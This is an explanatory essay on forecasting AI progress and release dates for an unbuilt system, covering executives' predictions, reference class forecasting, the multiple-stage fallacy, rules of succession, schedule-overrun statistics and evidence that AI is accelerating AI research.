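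Benaich's team grades its own predictions in the State of AI Report, and self-grading can be badly inaccurate. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions from 1999. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The State of AI Report at least publishes a reason for every verdict. Its 48% is not comparable with a coin toss, because the team deliberately picks unusual events.

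### What company heads said

The claims below come from the heads of four leading developers. Musk made his in a *New York Times* interview, a post on X and a talk at Davos. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman made his in two 2025 essays, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made his to reporters in London.

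| Who and when | Event | Deadline | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | "less than five years from now" | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | "next year", probably | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that seems, in an hour's conversation, "like a generally well educated human" | Could be "two or three years" | Met, at least in writing |
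| Amodei, October 2024 | AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can also work alone for weeks | "could come as early as 2026" | Met in parts of mathematics, not across most fields |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | 2025, with "may" | First part met, second disputed |
| Altman, June 2025 | "systems that can figure out novel insights" | 2026, "likely" | Met |
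| Hassabis, March 2025 | Progress toward AI with all the complicated capabilities of people | Five to ten years | Not due until 2030 to 2035 |

Altman's forecast for 2026 came true in May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). Company heads tend to be right about forecasts like this one, which predict a limited event about a year away. OpenAI's forecast of a research intern was of the same kind.

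The broad claims have done worse. Musk's three are versions of one forecast with a moving deadline, much like his dates for self-driving Teslas. Amodei used "could" and Altman used "may", which makes a miss hard to prove, because something that could have happened in 2026 didn't have to. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Three thousand days end in December 2032 and five thousand in mid-2038, so that forecast can't be called late for years. Hassabis has been the most cautious of the four, but the record of test scores suggests that forecasts can also be too cautious.

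### Early capability and late dependability

Several of these verdicts depend on whether a system has to do something once or every time. Suppose an AI fails at a certain job half the time, and its failure rate halves every six months. Its developer can show a success today, but the AI will take 2.8 years to reach 99% reliability and 4.5 years to reach 99.9%. A forecaster who predicted the first success and one who predicted dependable use could be years apart and both be right.

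*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 such questions, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. A system that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

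The gap is wider in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

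Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same split. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of doing each easier task and a 20% chance of doing each harder one by the end of the year. When she scored the forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems had perfect scores at that summer's mathematics olympiad, and new theorems had met her harder mathematics forecast in spirit. But she couldn't find a clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

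A system that succeeds only sometimes can still be useful in mathematics. If one attempt in a hundred gives a correct proof, a computer can check all hundred and keep the correct one. This doesn't work for tasks that can be done only once, such as holding a wedding. Reliability matters less where results are easy to check, which may be why AI companies' revenue has grown so fast while their models still make mistakes that a careful employee wouldn't.

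### The range in late 2026

Patel wrote in 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

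The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, so he doesn't rule out something like Patel's forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
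| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI, by a fairly easy test | About 2033 (median) |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a still later median date for advanced AI, 2060. Their forecast and the 2023 survey both predate most of the progress described here, and the Metaculus median has moved from about 2070 to 2033 since 2020. Averaging the dates in the table would be a mistake because they are for different events. For example, AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028, and people could still be doing many jobs in 2040.

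Much of the disagreement between Patel and Erdil is about how far AI research resembles mathematics. Some AI research does, because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate. Choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing time is harder to check, and models were weak at that sort of judgement in Epoch's test. AI already speeds up some AI research, which is a reason to lean toward the earlier dates.

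### Measured trends and unbuilt designs

Forecasts of test scores extend a trend in existing data. *Situational Awareness* does this with computing power and efficiency, which Aschenbrenner expected to increase the effective computing behind a model about tenfold each year. The AI Futures Project uses the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Both forecasts also require a judgment about what point on the trend is equivalent to a human researcher or engineer, and no measurement settles that. Patel's forecast goes further by extending a trend in mathematics to other fields.

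People can see when a trend is failing. Within a year of publishing *AI 2027*, the forecasters knew that events were running at about two thirds of their scenario's pace, and could adjust its dates before any of them came due.

Other forecasts depend on an invention. LeCun's prediction that a new kind of system will replace today's language models by 2030 is one, and Markram's prediction of a brain simulation within ten years was another. Hassabis's date partly depends on invention too, because he has said that general AI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Such forecasts may have no trend to extrapolate until somebody has built and tested the missing part.

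Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. A company that names a single year for a design with an unsolved part is claiming to know far more than McCarthy did, and the reader can reasonably ask what justifies the narrower estimate.

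## Estimating a date for a system that exists only on paper

In January 2027, a hypothetical company publishes the architecture of a bookkeeping agent and promises general release by the end of December 2028. The agent would keep a small firm's accounts and learn permanently from every correction. Two of its four parts, a widely used language model and a link to accounting software, already work. The other two have never run. One is a memory module that changes the model itself whenever a customer corrects the agent, and the other is a controller that decides which corrections to keep.

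A forecaster can make a numerical estimate from that promise, though many of the inputs are guesses. Each guess below is labeled "assumed", so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### The event and the grader

"General release" would let the company sell an agent that forgets half its corrections. The forecaster therefore writes down a stricter event: by 31 December 2028, any business in the United States can buy the agent without a waiting list, and in a test on 1,000 entries of kinds that customers have already corrected once, it repeats the mistake in fewer than 1%. An accounting firm with no stake in the company chooses the entries and counts the mistakes. (Both thresholds are assumed.)

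This definition doesn't mention the memory module, so the event has still happened if the company gets the same result another way. Someone who has invested in the module's patents would need a narrower definition that requires the module, which is less likely to be met.

### Whether it will ever work, and when

It helps to estimate separately whether the agent will ever reach release and how long release will take if it does. If p is the chance that it ever happens, and F(t) is the share of successful projects that finish by month t, then

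P(release by month t) = p × F(t).

The probability that the system is ever released (p) and the distribution of release dates if it is (F) depend on different evidence. A shortage of staff mostly affects F, while a flaw in the basic idea mostly affects p. Estimating them separately also avoids the common mistake of giving a median release date for a system that will probably never be released. If p is below 50%, there is no date by which release is more likely than not.

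The forecaster can estimate p by dividing the work into stages and estimating the chance that the project passes each one, given that it has passed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of passing it (assumed) | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The memory module works in a small prototype | 0.7 | 70% |
| It still helps at full size, joined to the other parts | 0.6 | 42% |
| The whole agent is dependable enough to pass the test | 0.7 | 29% |
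| The company still has the money and the wish to release it | 0.8 | 24% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four stages gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 24%. The agent therefore fails about three times in four, even though each stage is more likely than not to succeed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, warned against this method and called its misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

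Trump won the nomination, but one surprising result can't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong. The 74% is more informative, because it suggests that the stages were not independent. A candidate who gets through four of them has shown a strength that will help with the other two.

Yudkowsky describes three errors. People multiply the chances of each stage without imagining how much they would have learned from the earlier successes. They overlook other ways of reaching the goal. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. In the bookkeeping case, splitting each of the four stages into three and assuming a chance of 0.8 for each of the twelve would lower the estimate from 24% to 7%. Keeping it at 24% would require an average chance of 0.89, which many people would hesitate to give.

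Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his chances already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he knew of no other likely route. He admitted that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales from the share of visitors who pass each step toward a purchase, and do better than by guessing the total. He also thought that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy.

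Both are right about something, and the errors can be corrected. To see how much the dependence between stages matters, suppose the design is either sound or weak, with an assumed 50% chance of each. A sound design passes each of four stages 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time (also assumed). The chance of passing a stage, averaged over both kinds, is 70%, and 0.7 to the power of 4 is 24%. The correct answer is

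0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 36%.

The difference arises because a design that has passed three stages is probably sound, so its chance of passing the fourth is 84%, not 70%. A forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of passing each stage on the assumption that the design has passed all the earlier ones.

The stage table already gives conditional chances, so this correction shouldn't be applied to it again. It does leave out other routes. If the memory module fails, the company might store corrections in an ordinary database, and if the company runs out of money, a larger one might buy the project. Giving each failed stage an assumed one in four chance of rescue changes the chances to 0.775, 0.70, 0.775 and 0.85, and their product is 36%. (It is a coincidence that both corrections give the same figure.)

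### Reference class forecasting

The stage method is an inside view, built from the details of this design. Reference class forecasting starts instead from how similar projects turned out. The forecaster

1. defines the event and the moment from which to measure,
2. chooses one or more classes of past projects, before looking at how they ended,
3. counts every project that started, including the cancelled and unfinished ones,
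4. works out how many succeeded and how their schedule ratios were spread, and
5. applies those figures to the new project, adjusting only for differences that have good evidence behind them.

One reference class for the bookkeeping agent is ordinary business AI projects, about half of which get from a prototype to production. The company has no prototype yet, so with an assumed 60% chance of building one, this class gives a 30% chance of reaching production. A second class is new architectures that companies published several years ago. Suppose a search finds 20 of them, of which three reached general release, 15 stopped and two are still going. The success rate is then between 15% and 25%, depending on the last two, or about 20%. The third class is the company's own earlier products, of which it released two out of three (assumed), or 67%.

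These classes differ by a factor of more than three. Before averaging them, the forecaster should check that they measure the same thing, as with the class that began at the prototype, and then find out what explains the remaining gap. If the company's earlier products were simple and built from proven parts, its 67% is weak evidence about an untried memory module.

Whatever disagreement is left has to be settled by judgement. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for a philanthropic funder, recommends deriving a rough figure or limit from each class and giving it weight according to its relevance. With assumed weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the three classes give

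0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 67% = 33%.

That is close to the 36% from the corrected stages, so a third is a reasonable value for p. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the same person chose the inputs to both estimates. Reporting the range as well is more honest, and if a customer would decide differently at 20% than at 67%, it is worth paying someone to study the classes further.

The time estimate needs a reference class in which delay is measured from the first announced date. The closest in the records is Little's 106 software projects, which took twice as long on average as first estimated. Assuming a sigma of 0.5 again, the median ratio of actual to estimated time is 1.76, or about 42 months for a 24-month plan. The weapons programmes had a median ratio of 1.43, which would give 34 months, but some of their first estimates were made when the programmes were already under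 way. The table uses Little's projects and a p of one third.

| By the end of month | Share of successful projects finished | Chance that the agent is out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (the promised date) | 13% | 4% |
| 36 | 37% | 12% |
| 48 | 60% | 20% |
| 60 | 76% | 25% |
| 72 | 86% | 29% |
| Ever | 100% | 33% |

If the forecaster noticed this company only because its date was the earliest of several, the true chances are probably a little lower.

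There is some evidence that the method improves accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare it with simulations and with forecasts based on a project's progress so far. They found it the most accurate for both time and cost. In a forecasting tournament on world politics, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which included comparison classes, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't all be attributed to comparison classes.

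Neither result comes from untried AI architectures, which have fewer similar predecessors. The method probably helps more with estimating many dates than with estimating one, as it did for the students who applied their past record to a computer tutorial.

### Parts that nobody has ever built

Suppose the memory module depends on a problem that researchers have worked on for eight years without success. There may be no similar problems to base an estimate on, but those eight years are still evidence about how long a solution might take.

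The oldest way to use such evidence is Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at

(S + 1)/(T + 2).

The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so something that has never happened still gets a chance above zero. After eight years without a success, the chance of one in the ninth year is 1/10.

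Years are an arbitrary unit, though. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. To remove the dependence on units, Sevilla and Erdil recommend, for an event that hasn't happened in T years, a chance of

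1/(1 + t/T)

that it won't happen in the next t years either. For the memory problem this is 1/(1 + 2/8), or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of a solution in the next two years.

The formula can badly mislead when people have only just started working on a hard problem. If researchers had started on the memory problem one year ago, the formula would give a 67% chance of success within the next two years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

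Davidson's "semi-informative priors" deal with this by replacing the optimistic starting point. Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson chooses a lower chance for the first year, 1/N, with the help of reference classes. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is

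1/(N + n),

and the chance of at least one success in the next t years is

t/(N + n + t − 1).

If we assume that similar problems take 20 years to reach a 50% chance of being solved, N is 21. After eight failed years, the chance of a solution in the next two is 2/30, or 7%, about a third of what the time-invariant rule gives. Replacing the assumed 70% for the first stage with 7% would reduce the original chain's result from 24% to about 2%, so one unsolved part can affect the estimate more than everything else in the document.

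Davidson developed the method to estimate when general capability would arrive. Counting from 1956, the usual starting date for the field of AI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson also considered four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build and well-known mathematical conjectures. About one in 170 of those conjectures is solved in a given year. From the reference classes, Davidson estimated that the chance of success in the first year was between 1/1000 and 1/100. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of general capability by 2036 was 4%.

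That figure treats each calendar year as a trial. It rose to 8% when Davidson instead counted growth in research effort, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power, because both were increasing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It dates from 2021 and deliberately ignores how close existing systems are to the goal. By late 2026, existing systems provide most of the evidence, so the overall estimate is unsuitable as a current forecast. The method is still useful for a part with no working version and no measured trend.

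If the first-year chance of success was already low, even a long run of failures lowers the yearly chance very little. For example, another 64 failed years reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/364.

### Updating after a missed date

It is now the end of December 2029, month 36, and the bookkeeping agent still isn't on sale. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' records of late IT projects give a way to revise the estimate. In their fit, with an exponent of 3.3, the share of late projects whose schedule ratio exceeds x is

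S(x) = (x/1.08)^(−2.3), for x above 1.08.

Month 36 of a 24-month plan is a ratio of 1.5. Among projects that have already passed 1.5, the share that go on to exceed x is S(x)/S(1.5), or (x/1.5)^(−2.3). The median is the value of x at which this share is one half:

x = 1.5 × 2^(1/2.3) = 2.03, or about 49 months in total.

The mean of such a curve is its starting point multiplied by 2.3/(2.3 − 1):

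1.5 × 2.3/1.3 = 2.65, or about 64 months in total.

Even assuming it will finish, a project that was due a year ago therefore has a median remaining time of almost 13 months. Under this curve, the median total time is always 1.35 times the time already spent, so the median wait grows with the delay. At month 48, it would be 17 months.

Lateness also lowers the chance that the agent will ever arrive. Suppose that chance was 50% at the start (assumed), and that every project that finishes runs at least 8% over (also assumed, to match the curve). The share of eventual finishers still unfinished at month 36 is

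S(1.5) = (1.5/1.08)^(−2.3) = 47%.

Of 100 projects that start with a 50% chance of ever finishing, about 73.5 are still unfinished, made up of 23.5 that will finish late and 50 that never will. The chance that an unfinished project will ever finish is therefore 23.5/73.5, or 32%. With the bookkeeping agent's starting chance of one third, it is 19%.

The 8% assumption makes these figures rather generous. If half of all projects that finish are assumed to do so within 8% of the plan, only 12 late finishers would remain out of the original 100 projects, and the 50% chance of finishing would fall to 19%. But lateness is weaker evidence of failure in a class of projects that usually run very late. With the curve for Little's projects, 63% of finishers would still be at work at month 36, so the chance of finishing would fall only to 39%, though the median finish would move out to 54 months.

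Suppose the company now promises release by month 42. On the IT curve, 30% of projects that are unfinished at month 36 but eventually finish do so by month 42. Multiplying this by the 32% chance that the project finishes at all gives about a one in ten chance of meeting the new date. Good evidence of progress could raise this a lot, but the company's renewed confidence is not such evidence.

### Which evidence should move the estimate

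The stage table shows how much each kind of news changes the estimate. Passing a stage divides the estimate by the chance of passing it, so passing the stage most likely to fail raises the estimate most. The table starts from the uncorrected 24% to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Evidence, strongest first | New chance of eventual release |
|---|---|
| The finished agent passes the accounting firm's test | 80% |
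| Outsiders confirm that the memory module helps at full size | 56% |
| Outsiders run a small prototype and it works | 34% |
| The company reports a working prototype but lets nobody try it | 29% |
| The company finishes collecting its data on time | Little change |
| The company publishes a longer design or hires well-known staff | Little change |

The 29% estimate is based on the assumption that the company would report success in 40% of the cases in which the module didn't really work. Running code is therefore stronger evidence when outsiders can use it. Results at larger scale are stronger still, since many changes to the Transformer seemed to help when their inventors tested them but made no difference elsewhere.

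A company's silence can change the estimate more than an announcement does. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the company would have shown a prototype by month 12 if the module worked, and no chance if it didn't. If the company has shown nothing by then, the chance that the module works falls from 70% to 32%, and the chance of release falls from 24% to 11%.

Milestones are better evidence about the release date than about whether the agent will ever work. If the company planned its first two for months 3 and 6 and reached them in months 5 and 10 (assumed figures), its ratio of actual to planned time so far is 1.67, which suggests a release around month 40. That may be too early, because teams often do the easy work first. A milestone is most informative when it covers an unproven part of the agent.

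It is best to decide in advance which events will require a new estimate, as Sarma and colleagues advise governments to do for AI in general. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Naming such events in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to explain them away when they happen.

### When AI writes much of the code

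Little's projects and the IT records come from a time when people wrote nearly all software. If AI now does much of that work, 42 months may be far too long.

The best outside evidence of faster development comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

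Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also based its conclusions largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check the most important part. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

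Even if the figure of two were exact, new products wouldn't necessarily arrive in half the time. METR measured how fast a laboratory improves a kind of model it already knows how to build. The bookkeeping company has to make an untried part work and then convince customers to trust it with their accounts.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes agents started by other agents, and many run at once. An agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours on a discovery. The figure doesn't measure how much research got done, how good it was or how many people would have been needed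 to do it.

OpenAI reports that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects that as AI takes over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will fill more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

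Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster AI would have to make researchers work to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times.

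In this model, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. The model is very simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The result matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times, though developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Trials can no longer easily measure how AI affects developers' speed. METR (2026) thinks that paying $50 an hour in its second trial, instead of $150, probably made developers more reluctant to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

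AI seems to speed up judgement least. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include tasks with no automatic check. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, even though the length of the tasks that models can complete was still growing exponentially. Some other steps depend on the calendar. The bookkeeping agent has to get through a real year-end with real customers, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for one.

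The next table divides the 42 months into steps. All its figures are assumed.

| Step | Months without AI | Speed-up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing code | 12 | 4 times | 3 |
| Training runs and experiments | 10 | 1.25 times | 8 |
| Deciding what to try and what the results mean | 6 | 1.5 times | 4 |
| Trial with customers, including a year-end | 8 | None | 8 |
| Security reviews, contracts and approvals | 6 | 1.2 times | 5 |
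| Total | 42 | 1.5 times | 28 |

Even if coding took no time, the total would still be 25 months. Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed the same kind of limit in AI research, where work other than coding caps the gain from faster coding.

The 28-month figure applies only if the company's plan ignored AI, which is unlikely for an AI company in 2027. If the planned 24 months already assume faster tools, the forecaster can't subtract the saving again. The estimate then depends on the schedule ratio, and there is no obvious reason why better tools would make plans more accurate. A team that overestimates how much time AI will save will run even later. With the same spread of outcomes and a p of one third, the chance of release by month 24 is 13% if the plan left AI out and stays at 4% if the plan fully allowed for it.

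Faster coding may have a larger effect on the chance that the agent ever works. A team that can build a replacement for a failed module in two weeks can try many of them. If that raises the chance of rescue at the three technical stages from one in four to one in two (assumed), p rises from 36% to 49%. But everyone else has the same tools, and a rival's general model might gain the ability to remember corrections before the company finishes its agent, which would make the company less likely to release it.

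For now, a forecaster can reasonably keep the old schedule ratios, shorten only the steps that a plan clearly hasn't shortened already, and revise the estimate every few months instead of once a year. Grok 5 slipped by at least 11 months while AI companies were rapidly adopting AI tools, but OpenAI announced its research intern on time. Two cases are too few to tell whether the ratios are changing. Projects that companies planned in 2026 with AI agents in mind will provide better evidence as their dates come due, if someone recorded those dates at the start and counts the projects that never finish.
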